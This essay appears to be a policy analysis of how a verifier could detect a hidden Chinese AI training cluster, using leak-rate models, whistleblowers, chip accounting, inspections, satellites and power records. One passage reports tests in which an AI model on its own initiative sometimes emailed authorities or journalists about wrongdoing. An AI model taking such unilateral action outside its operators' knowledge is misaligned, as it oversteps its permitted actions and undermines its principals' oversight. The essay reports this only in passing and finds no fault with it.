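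Defectors can also mislead a verifier. Another Iraqi, code-named Curveball, invented a story about mobile biological laboratories, and the US government used the story to justify invading Iraq in 2003. Kamel had told UNSCOM, largely correctly, that Iraq had already destroyed its banned weapons, but his account received far less attention. A verifier therefore needs documents, photographs or an inspection to confirm what a defector reports.

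Syria's secret reactor at Al Kibar came to light without any publicly known defector from the project. According to press accounts, Israeli agents copied photographs of the interior from a Syrian official's computer. Israel bombed the site in September 2007, about six years after construction began, and the International Atomic Energy Agency later concluded that it was very likely a reactor. Some accounts also credit an Iranian general who disappeared earlier that year, so a human source may have helped.

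These four programs are a biased sample because all of them became publicly known, and any program a government has kept completely secret would be missing from every such sample. South Africa came closer to keeping its program secret. It built six nuclear bombs with a workforce of probably about 1,000, and the public got confirmation only in 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had already dismantled them.

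### How soon a secret leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how the chance of a leak grows with the number of people who share a secret. Suppose that N people each have a probability p of leaking it in a given year, by accident or on purpose. As with the independent suppliers earlier, the chance of at least one leak that year is

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

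Grimes then treats φ as the average number of leaks a year, so the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−tφ).

Grimes estimated p from three American scandals, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached 50 percent by the time each one came out. The first was PRISM, a National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. The third involved unreliable forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory.

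| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

With the lowest rate, a secret shared by 5,000 people for five years gives φ ≈ 0.020 and

L = 1 − e^(−5 × 0.020) ≈ 10 percent.

Grimes used the lowest leak rate to favor the conspirators. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 percent chance of exposure. For 500 people, the chance is about 1 percent.

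The data are the model's main weakness. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that three cases are too few and that the head counts are guesses. The NSA figure counts the agency's entire workforce, though perhaps only hundreds knew about PRISM. If 300 people knew, the leak rate would be 100 times higher. Robbins also criticizes a calculus error in the formula for groups that shrink over time. Grimes (2016) fixed the error in *Correction*, and the results for groups of constant size didn't change.

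Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that the sample leaves out every secret that was kept, which could make the leak rate too high. The three cases also fit the model poorly. Snowden and the other two whistleblowers discovered wrongdoing in their organizations that they hadn't helped plan, and doctors had published results from the Tuskegee study in medical journals. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, states the formula more clearly but reuses the old leak rate, so the same objections apply.

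Biopreparat was more like a state-run AI breach, and it allows a rough test of Grimes's estimates. At even his lowest rate, a program of 65,000 people would have had a 50% chance of public exposure within three years. Biopreparat's exposure took about 17 years, from the convention's entry into force in 1975 to Yeltsin's admission in 1992. Applying Grimes's method to those figures gives about 0.64 leaks per million people per year, roughly a sixth of the lowest American rate. The program took time to reach its full size, but with half as many people the rate would still be only a third of Grimes's lowest. The Soviet police state, which restricted travel, apparently kept secrets better than the American agencies did.

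| Leak rate used | Chance of exposure in five years, 500 people | Chance of exposure in five years, 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Grimes's lowest | 1% | 10% |
| Grimes's highest | 44% | 97% |

These figures are for public exposure. A verifier could learn of a breach much sooner through a private report. Pasechnik reported to British intelligence more than two years before the Russian government admitted anything publicly. The Manhattan Project employed over 100,000 people and stayed out of the news until August 1945, so by Grimes's measure it kept its secret. But by then the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall had passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union.

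Private reports have a drawback too, because an intelligence service may withhold one to protect its source or avoid a diplomatic crisis, as Britain and the United States did in 1989. If an agreement's members gave the verifier such reports only when it suited them, a breach could continue for years after someone reported it.

Hagen points out that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. The hidden cluster could exceed the draft agreement's training limit within hours of starting work, so a report would be most useful during the roughly three years it took to build.

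### How many people the hidden cluster would need

No public count exists of the people involved in a project like this, so the estimates below are rough and based partly on real projects. DeepSeek credited about 200 people with its R1 model in early 2025. A data center drawing 250 megawatts would need a few hundred people to run, repair and guard it, and several thousand to build it.

| Group | People involved | People who would know it was a secret AI cluster |
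|---|---|---|
| Builders and equipment installers | 3,500 | 40 |
| Data center operators, repair staff and guards | 600 | 130 |
| Researchers and engineers training the models | 200 | 200 |
| Huawei hardware and software specialists | 100 | 60 |
| Workers who make, divert and deliver chips and memory | 500 | 30 |
| Officials, planners and power company staff | 100 | 40 |
| Total | 5,000 | 500 |

The second column is the hardest to estimate. If the state restricted knowledge as tightly as Vector did, only about 36 of the 5,000 would officially know the project's full purpose. But people training a large model can hardly avoid knowing that they are doing so, whereas a Soviet biologist could believe for a while that a germ was for testing a vaccine. The state could still hide from many of them that the site is undeclared.

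The NSA and Biopreparat rates come from entire workforces, so they are best applied to all 5,000 people, which gives about a 2 to 10 percent chance of public exposure over five years. The FBI rate comes from a group in which a larger share of the staff could have known about the problem. Applying it to the 500 people with real knowledge gives a 44 percent chance. The lower range seems more likely for China, because the state would screen and watch such a project's staff much more closely than the FBI watched its forensic scientists. Private reports would raise the total chance of detection by an unknown amount.

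A verifier might have a better chance with a larger program. At Grimes's lowest rate, a cluster ten times the size, with 50,000 workers, would have a 60 percent chance of public exposure in five years. But the state wouldn't need ten times as many researchers, so the number of well-informed people would grow more slowly than the number of builders.

### What an employee could gain by reporting

Competition authorities offer leniency to individuals as well as to companies. Under a 1994 US policy, an employee who reports a cartel before the Department of Justice knows about it can escape prosecution. The employee must cooperate fully and can't have led the cartel or forced others to join. Employees can therefore compete with their own company to confess first, since a manager can act before the board decides whether to. Britain's competition authority pays informants up to £250,000, and in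 2025 the Department of Justice began offering them up to 30 percent of the fine in some criminal cases.

A foreign verifier can offer the same reward, but it can't promise an engineer in China freedom from prosecution there. The closest substitute is to help the engineer leave the country, so researchers designing AI verification have proposed asylum for whistleblowers, along with interviews outside the employee's home country and communication channels that a government can't easily monitor.

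An invented example illustrates what such an offer has to overcome. Let B be the value to the employee of a safe life abroad, P the cost of punishment, r the chance of getting caught before leaving, and H the harm to relatives who stay behind. Fleeing and reporting is worthwhile if

(1 − r)B − rP − H > 0.

If B is 10, P is 100 and no relatives are at risk, the employee can accept up to a 9 percent chance of getting caught. If H is 5, the limit falls to 4.5 percent. If H is 10 or more, even a perfectly safe escape wouldn't be worth it. Helping the whole family leave could therefore encourage reporting more than a larger cash reward would.

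Ordinary asylum law may not be enough to protect someone who reports a state program. It covers people who fear persecution for reasons such as religion or political opinion, and the whistleblower's own government could claim that it only wanted to prosecute them for stealing state secrets. Applications can also take years. The United States has a faster route for people of intelligence value, but the law limits it to 100 people a year, including family members. An AI agreement could require every member to admit a whistleblower and close relatives immediately, and to decide later whether the report was true.

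Without such a promise, a leaker may have to turn to a rival government. Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013, which has made it easier for American officials to question his motives. An international verifier would be a more respectable place to report than a foreign spy agency, and it could appeal to an employee who wants the agreement enforced but doesn't want to betray their country.

Someone who stays in the country needs a safe way to send information. In October 2024 the CIA published instructions in Mandarin for contacting it through software that hides a user's identity. Using that software in China could itself attract attention. A secret site would probably have no connection to the outside internet, so a worker might have to memorize the important facts and send them from somewhere else. The site's location, approximate number of chips and opening date alone would give a verifier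 a lot to check.

Routine interviews could protect informants. If inspectors talked privately with 200 randomly chosen employees of declared laboratories every year, the state couldn't easily tell which one had mentioned a secret site. Inspectors could also ask where former colleagues had gone. A laboratory that had lost 40 of its best engineers would need a believable explanation.

The record of such interviews is discouraging. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to take Iraqi scientists and their families abroad and question the scientists there. The inspectors interviewed no one outside Iraq before the war began in March 2003, and many scientists inside the country refused to talk without a witness or a tape recorder, presumably so they could prove to their government that they had revealed nothing. Interviews are more likely to work if they are mandatory and start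 years before anyone suspects a breach.

### What China could do to stop them

A potential informant in China risks losing a job and being convicted of espionage, which can carry a life sentence, or death if it seriously harms the state. In 2016 state media reported that a court had sentenced Huang Yu, a technician who had worked on cryptography, to death for selling about 150,000 classified documents to a foreign intelligence service. Huang's wife and brother-in-law, who worked in the same field, also went to prison. The authorities publicize such cases partly to warn others, and relatives of potential informants would see this one as a warning too.

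Between 2010 and 2012, China broke up the CIA's network of informants in the country and killed at least a dozen of them, according to a 2017 New York Times report. U.S. investigators suspected a traitor inside the CIA, a flaw in its secret communications system, or both. A scientist deciding whether to trust a foreign verifier would have good reason to fear similar exposure.

Travel restrictions may be the state's most effective way to stop insiders from reporting a program. Pasechnik was in France when he defected, Vanunu had left Israel, and Kamel had crossed into Jordan. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterward that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. The authorities could want to protect trade secrets or keep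 talented people from leaving, so these reports don't point to a secret project. But the same measures would make it much harder for staff at a hidden cluster to report it.

Such measures have drawbacks for the state, because many Chinese AI researchers studied abroad and value contact with foreign colleagues. If only the secret project's staff had to stop traveling and publishing, others might notice their absence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. China could reduce this risk by restricting the whole field, but that would make its open laboratories less attractive to work in.

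### Replacing staff with AI agents

The state could also hire fewer people. AI already writes most of the code at leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an informal post on an effective altruism forum, considers how a company might use AI to keep very rapid AI progress secret. A few senior researchers could direct thousands of AI agents. The company could record everything the agents did, erase their memories and keep them inside its own network. It could also use AI to monitor the remaining employees and steer likely whistleblowers away from sensitive work.

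The post's scenario concerns private companies, and the post calls a secret intelligence explosion somewhat unlikely. Some of these steps would be easier for a state, which doesn't have to raise money from investors or attract customers. But AI agents can't pour concrete, replace failed chips or guard a gate. If they replaced 180 of the hidden cluster's 200 researchers and engineers, about 320 of the 500 well-informed people would remain. At a constant leak rate per person, the chance of exposure would fall by roughly a third.

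That understates the loss to a verifier, because the researchers are the people most likely to recognize a forbidden training run. A repair technician could report how many chips there were but might not know whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. The state could also choose 20 completely loyal researchers much more easily than 200.

The few who remained could have trouble convincing anyone. The post notes that the public has heard so many exaggerated claims about AI that it might dismiss a warning from one employee. In the comments, a reader suggests that a laboratory could spread false leaks to discredit real ones. The same reader thinks a whistleblower would need proof, such as internal correspondence or logs of the models' actions.

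AI agents could make that proof easier to obtain. People on a large team settle many things in conversation, but agents working through software can leave detailed records of almost every step. One senior researcher with access to those records could copy evidence that was once spread among dozens of colleagues. The state could tightly restrict access or delete the logs, but it would then have more trouble finding out why a training run failed or whether its agents were following instructions.

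An AI agent might also report the breach. In tests Anthropic described in May 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to email the authorities or journalists about serious wrongdoing. A state running its own models could train them not to do this and disconnect them from the internet, so a verifier shouldn't rely on it. But a state that used copied or hastily trained models would have to test them for this behavior, and the people running those tests would be additional witnesses.

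## What a verifier can do when no independent party is left

If the state can silence every company involved and watches its employees closely, the verifier has to find the hidden cluster itself. It can count chips, send inspectors and search from space. It can also negotiate for people outside the state's control to be present where companies make and use AI chips.

### Counting chips before the agreement starts

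An inspector can't tell that chips are missing without knowing how many there should be. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three tasks: finding chips that already exist, making sure new ones go to monitored sites, and stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, but had found the buildings for only 15 percent of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after further work.

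The count is especially uncertain in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's computing power, which puts the total near 2 million. The hidden cluster would be about 100,000, or 5 percent of that total, and the gap between the low and high smuggling estimates is 13 times as large.

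A verifier would add up the chips China had made and imported, subtract exports and scrap, and compare the result with China's declaration. To notice 100,000 missing H100-equivalents, it would need a margin of error below 5 percent, which would require the foundries' own records of wafers, yields and deliveries. After South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, nuclear inspectors similarly checked its declared uranium against the operating records of its enrichment plants. But South Africa had already decided to give up the bomb, while a state planning a breach could prepare false records at SMIC, CXMT and Huawei that agreed with one another.

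Foreign records are harder to falsify. TSMC has records of how many dies it shipped to Sophgo, and Samsung has records of how much memory it sold to China, so a verifier could check China's declaration of 910C chips against both. The verifier would have no such check on a 950PR with Chinese memory. The count will become less reliable as Chinese parts replace foreign ones, which is a good reason to collect the foreign records now, before anyone has negotiated an agreement.

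### Inspectors at chip factories

Once an agreement is in force, inspectors at the foundry could look for new chips leaving for undeclared sites. They could easily miss the cluster's 11,300 wafers in a yearly total of 240,000, but following a small sample would work much better. Foundries usually move wafers in sealed boxes of 25, so the cluster's wafers would fill 452 of the year's 9,600 boxes, or 4.7 percent. If inspectors chose 100 boxes at random and traced every chip in them to a declared data center, the chance of picking at least one of the cluster's boxes would be

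1 − (1 − 0.047)^100 ≈ 99 percent.

Even 30 boxes would give a 76 percent chance. The inspectors would have to choose the boxes themselves and follow them through packaging, which could take months. They would also have to watch the foundry destroy its scrap, in case it included good chips.

Foreign inspectors have lived beside sensitive factories before. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, up to 30 American inspectors monitored the gates of a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. But wafers would be easier to hide than missiles, since all 452 boxes would fit in one or two delivery trucks. Inspectors would therefore need access to the production line as well as the gate.

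*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also proposes working with foundries and design-software companies to check what new chips can do. TSMC or Synopsys could report honestly to a verifier about a Chinese customer, but SMIC would be reporting on the government that controls it, so its reports would add little without inspectors to check them.

Factory inspections can't find chips made before the agreement or in a secret foundry. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret foundry for leading AI chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. A state with its own toolmakers has a better chance than most of building one, because it could equip the foundry without ASML learning its location. Inspectors should therefore count lithography machines at companies such as Aishengna. Only five machines have been delivered so far, so even one missing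 machine would stand out.

### Why Scher and Thiergart would follow the chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centers.

A state can split a large cluster into small ones. Developers are learning to train a single model across distant sites, so 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each could do the work of one with 100,000. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state would gladly pay, say, 30 percent more to split a cluster this way. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. A state could power some sites with naval reactors, which produce tens of megawatts or more.

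An AI agreement regulates AI chips, which most data centers don't have. More than 80 percent of the data center industry's electricity goes to work other than AI, and some sites run secret government networks that no state wants foreigners to enter. Searching every data center would cause many arguments over buildings that have nothing to do with AI.

Fewer than 20 factories make the processors for AI chips, and a verifier can watch them much more easily than thousands of buildings. This advantage is weaker against a state that owns its foundries, because the state can refuse entry, but there are still few places to inspect.

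Inspectors can track a chip by starting from its known location and checking that it stays there. They can count chips and install cameras, or trusted servers can check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. That would show whether someone had moved the chip to another continent, but not from a declared building to a secret one nearby.

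The reply also proves nothing if someone else can fake it. Each chip signs its replies with a secret digital key, and anyone who copies the key can reply from somewhere else. An outsider would have to break into the chip to get the key, but Huawei could keep a copy when it made the chip. For Chinese chips, cameras and physical counts are therefore much safer than location signals, at least until foreign engineers can help design the security features and watch the factory install the keys.

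Scher and Thiergart also recommend monitoring data center construction. This is sensible because chip tracking can't find a chip that the baseline count missed.

### Inspecting data centers

Inspectors at a declared data center could count the chips, seal the racks and check whether the electricity use fits the declared work. But a state wouldn't declare a hidden cluster, so inspectors would also need the right to visit undeclared sites.

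The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and that member can't refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right. Governments may fear that an inspection that finds nothing will embarrass them, or that their rival will demand one in return. An AI agreement could require a fixed number of short-notice visits each year, so that ordering one wouldn't amount to an accusation.

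Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can delay entry for up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country. To empty the hidden cluster in that time, it would have to remove 5,300 racks, about 49 an hour, possibly in view of satellites. It could clear a site with 16 racks in an afternoon. The state would more likely leave the large cluster in place and call it a military command center. The convention lets a state cover sensitive equipment during a visit, and an AI agreement would probably need a similar rule. Inspectors should at least be able to measure the building's power and cooling from outside the covered rooms.

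### Satellites and electricity records

A verifier needs no permission to use satellites, which can find large data centers by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compare data centers of several sizes, assuming about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What satellite images would show |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | A very large site that would be difficult to conceal |
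| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |

In one test, a computer program found every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but the test didn't include sites that someone was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hiding a site of even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but can't be ruled out.

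The hidden cluster draws 250 megawatts, or 2.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a site with Huawei's chips would reach 10 megawatts at only 4,000 H100-equivalents. To keep every site below that size, the state would have to split the cluster among 25 sites.

More sites would also make random inspections more effective. Suppose China had 5,000 buildings that could each hold one of these small clusters, and inspectors visited 500 of them at random. They would have a 10 percent chance of finding a single site, but with 25 sites the chance of finding at least one would be

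1 − 0.9^25 ≈ 93 percent.

In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) combines this kind of calculation with electricity records for the United States. Even 16 H100s with cooling would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 homes. Few businesses use power that steadily, so an operator with an ordinary meter would be easy to spot. A more careful operator would hide the chips inside a factory that already uses at least five times as much power. Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips, but only about 50 industrial sites could hide 20,000.

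Utilities have already found illegal loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 million kilowatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at up to 4,000 sites. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters, and cut theft by more than 80 percent.

Parshall's method depends on trustworthy meters. BC Hydro wanted to find electricity thieves, but China's grid companies would belong to the same state as the hidden cluster. The method also leaves out sites with their own generators. A verifier could install sealed meters at major substations, where a 250-megawatt load would be easy to measure, but Chinese military planners would have good reason to object because the meters would give foreigners a live map of the country's power grid.

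### National intelligence

Intelligence agencies can search without the state's cooperation. They can intercept messages, follow payments, recruit officials and compare the results with satellite images. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing on their own. Scher suggests sting operations against people willing to sell chips to a secret project. These could catch a smuggler in Singapore but would be of little use against SMIC, which can deliver to its own government without looking for a buyer.

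Arms-control treaties from the 1970s onward protected some of this work by forbidding members to interfere with one another's satellites and other monitoring equipment. An AI agreement could do the same and also ban unusual concealment, such as roofs that hide a data center's cooling equipment. The verifier could then treat the concealment as a breach without proving what was underneath.

The main difficulty is convincing other countries without exposing the source. A short-notice inspection solves part of this problem, because the agency only has to give inspectors an address.

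How likely detection has to be depends on what the state hopes to gain. Parshall cites a rule from inspection theory: a rational state cheats only if its chance of getting caught is less than

gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

If the gain from a breach equals the penalty, a 50 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance of detection must be 90 percent. A government that expected AI to decide its survival might accept almost any risk, so a heavier penalty could deter it more cheaply than another thousand inspections.

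### How six layers would work together

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect any single verification method to have weaknesses, so they propose six that fail in different ways. They intend each method to be able to verify compliance by itself, so a state that learned to fake one would still have to defeat the other five.

| Layer | What it would check | Could it detect a cluster of undeclared Chinese chips? |
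|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip has run | Only if the verifier had vetted the chips at the factory |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | No, because nobody would install them |
| Power and other sensors | Whether the declared work explains all the activity | No, for the same reason |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees know | Yes, if someone can report safely |
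| Interviews | Whether employees' accounts agree | Yes, if inspectors reach the right people |
| National intelligence | Messages, payments and human sources | Yes |

If each of the six layers independently missed half of all breaches, a figure chosen only for illustration, all six would miss 1.6 percent of them (0.5^6). Only the last three layers could detect a cluster built entirely from undeclared chips, so the chance of missing one would be 12.5 percent. The real chance may be higher, because the same Chinese security service would be working against whistleblowers, interviewers and foreign spies, so those layers may not fail independently.

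The technical layers are also unfinished. Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around them until researchers solve several hardware and software problems. The layers that rely on people could start much sooner. For a state with its own chip industry, the technical layers would be most useful for stopping it from secretly using declared chips. To cheat, it would then have to build a separate hidden supply.

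### Giving foreign suppliers a duty to report

A verifier can require suppliers who know too little to find out more and report it. The nuclear Additional Protocol, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted in 1997 after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear work, provides a model. Under it, governments report exports of listed nuclear equipment every three months, including the quantity, the destination and the place where the buyer intends to use it. The agency can then ask the importing country to confirm the details.

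An AI agreement could require the same for lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory and important spare parts. It should also cover service visits, since most of the machines are already in China. After each visit, ASML would report the machine's serial number, address and wafer count, and inspectors could compare these with SMIC's declaration.

This goes further than the checks exporters make now. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* explains that reviewing a buyer's public records can screen out suspicious customers before a sale but can't monitor what happens afterward. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that chip producers should verify that their products reach only authorized buyers. If TSMC had needed to report where Sophgo would install millions of AI dies, it would have had to ask Sophgo long before TechInsights opened a Huawei processor.

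The duty would also give more suppliers a reason to seek leniency. A supplier that has honestly noticed nothing has no offense to confess, but signing a false declaration is an offense that the supplier's own government can punish.

Immunity might still not be enough to get a supplier to report. Suppose a supplier expects another $200 million in profit from its Chinese customers and would lose all of it by reporting them. If it stays silent, it has a 10 percent chance of being caught and fined $1 billion, an expected cost of $100 million, so it does better to stay silent. It would report if the chance of being caught were above 20 percent, or if its government offered a reward of more than $100 million. These figures are invented, but they show why a leniency program needs both inspections and compensation for lost business.

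The supplier also needs a single promise of immunity that covers every country that could punish it. A Japanese company that confessed to its own government would gain little if the United States then fined it for the same sales. Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States could agree to honor immunity granted by any of the four, with full protection only for the first supplier to report.

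### Jointly staffed sites

Another way to create an independent party is to put foreigners on the permanent staff of important sites. The United States has kept full-time government inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978, according to Scher. An AI agreement could likewise station international teams at advanced foundries, packaging plants and large data centers.

Such inspectors could pass all five questions in the independence test. They would know what normal production looked like and would be present during a breach. Their own governments would employ them, could reward or punish them, and would have to give them diplomatic immunity and private communications. Packaging plants may be the best place for them, because a processor and its memory are joined there and each finished chip can receive a serial number.

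The state would keep the hidden cluster away from these sites. But it would then need a second packaging line with its own machines, engineers and supply of memory, all of which it would also have to hide.

### Cost, spying and substitution

Inspections would probably cost little compared with the industry they covered. The IAEA's regular budget for nuclear inspections is less than €200 million a year, while Huawei's Horinger site alone cost an estimated $6.4 billion. Parshall finds that many American scenarios would need no more than about 30,000 site visits a year, the number that US workplace-safety inspectors already make. Delays at foundries and data centers during inspections could cost more than the inspections themselves.

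Spying is a more serious objection. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. China would reasonably expect foreign inspectors at SMIC to look for trade secrets as well as missing wafers. *Article VII* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty says inspectors should receive only the information they need and should treat sensitive sites differently. They could count boxes without seeing the chip designs, or use a measuring device that both governments had examined and that gave only yes-or-no answers. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions, states could probably verify rules for AI data centers within a few years with serious effort. That is encouraging for declared sites, but it doesn't show that anyone could find a hidden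 one.

The hardest objection to answer is that Chinese foundries could replace a supplier that reported on them. The MATCH Act would speed this up. Reporting duties would therefore work best in the next few years. A verifier could extend that period by offering better machines and service to foundries that accept monitoring. This would also help China make more chips, so it makes sense only if inspectors can follow where the extra chips go.

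### How much could China hide before a deal?

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) previewed on July 9, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, auditors in chip factories would track new chips, investigators would trace old ones through customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and both countries would move their chips to data centers that the other could inspect.

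A supplement to the scenario estimates how much AI computing power China could hide if it started one year before the deal. It assumes that China runs the diversion well and that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. It estimates that China could then obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent range) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone detects the project.

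In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so these figures can be compared with the hidden cluster.

| Estimate | Share of world computing power | H100-equivalents | Number of hidden clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 0.1% | 200,000 | 2 |
| Secret project in one branch of the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 | 5 |
| Median | 0.75% | 1.5 million | 15 |
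| High end | 1.4% | 2.8 million | 28 |

Even the low end is twice the size of the hidden cluster, so under the team's assumptions, China could very probably hide a cluster of 100,000.

The larger amounts would be hard to obtain without outsiders. The median diversion is more than Huawei's entire projected output with Chinese memory in 2028, the year before the scenario's deal, so China would have to add older chips, foreign memory or smuggled Nvidia hardware. Foreign suppliers and brokers would know about some of those purchases. A diversion at the low end would take about a fifth of Huawei's output that year and might need no outside help.

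The AI Futures Project thinks a secret project of this kind would be slow as well as hard to hide. In a discussion below *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan wrote that such a project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading laboratories had before the deal. The defender gave it around a 10 percent chance of matching top human experts before 2040 without being detected, and gave the deal itself a 50 percent chance of collapsing or seriously weakening by then.

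These are judgments rather than measurements, and the team says its members had different intuitions about secret projects while writing the scenario. Critics have also challenged several of the assumptions behind these judgments.

A small secret project could make up for its lack of chips with a better algorithm. The plan requires AI companies to publish their research, so a secret laboratory could read about any breakthrough. A reader pointed out that 1.5 million H100-equivalents might run more than a million simulated human brains, if a brain needs about 10^15 operations a second. The plan's defenders reply that most algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, and that researchers have looked for brain-like methods for years without success. Their argument is reasonable about the past, but it may be a poor guide to the 2030s because AI now does much of the research.

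Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a different problem. Plan A lets both countries build enormous numbers of chips while limiting their use, so if the deal collapsed, either side could suddenly use its chips for a very rapid advance. To deter this, each country would put its data centers where the other could destroy the chips after a violation, with Chinese sites in Canada, for example, and American ones in Mongolia. Forethought objects that this works only if the countries detect violations quickly and reliably.

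The diversion estimate strengthens that objection because it concerns chips that China could hide without leaving *unambiguous* evidence. The United States might have to decide whether to destroy data centers worth hundreds of billions of dollars on the basis of a suspicious satellite image and a gap in Huawei's accounts. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a review of the plan, criticizes it for having no procedure for settling such disputes. In a later discussion, the reviewer contrasted this with nuclear deterrence, in which radar gives a fairly clear sign of an attack. An author of the plan replied that even case-by-case bargaining would improve on today's situation and invited critics to suggest something better. Compulsory inspections after a suspicious finding would be an obvious place to start.

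The review also warns that governments could use the monitoring to read almost everything people ask AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers that registering and inspecting chip factories, buyers and data centers resembles the ordinary regulation of food. The comparison works well for factory inspections, but less well once inspectors can see what the chips are computing. Inspectors don't need to see that to find a hidden cluster.

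China might not agree to any of this. The review doubts that a confident, rising power would accept such intrusive inspections to avoid falling behind. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* adds that Chinese policy supports AI safety but insists on sovereignty and homegrown technology. As China replaces foreign suppliers, a verifier depends more on inspectors inside Chinese factories, and Beijing has less reason to let them in.
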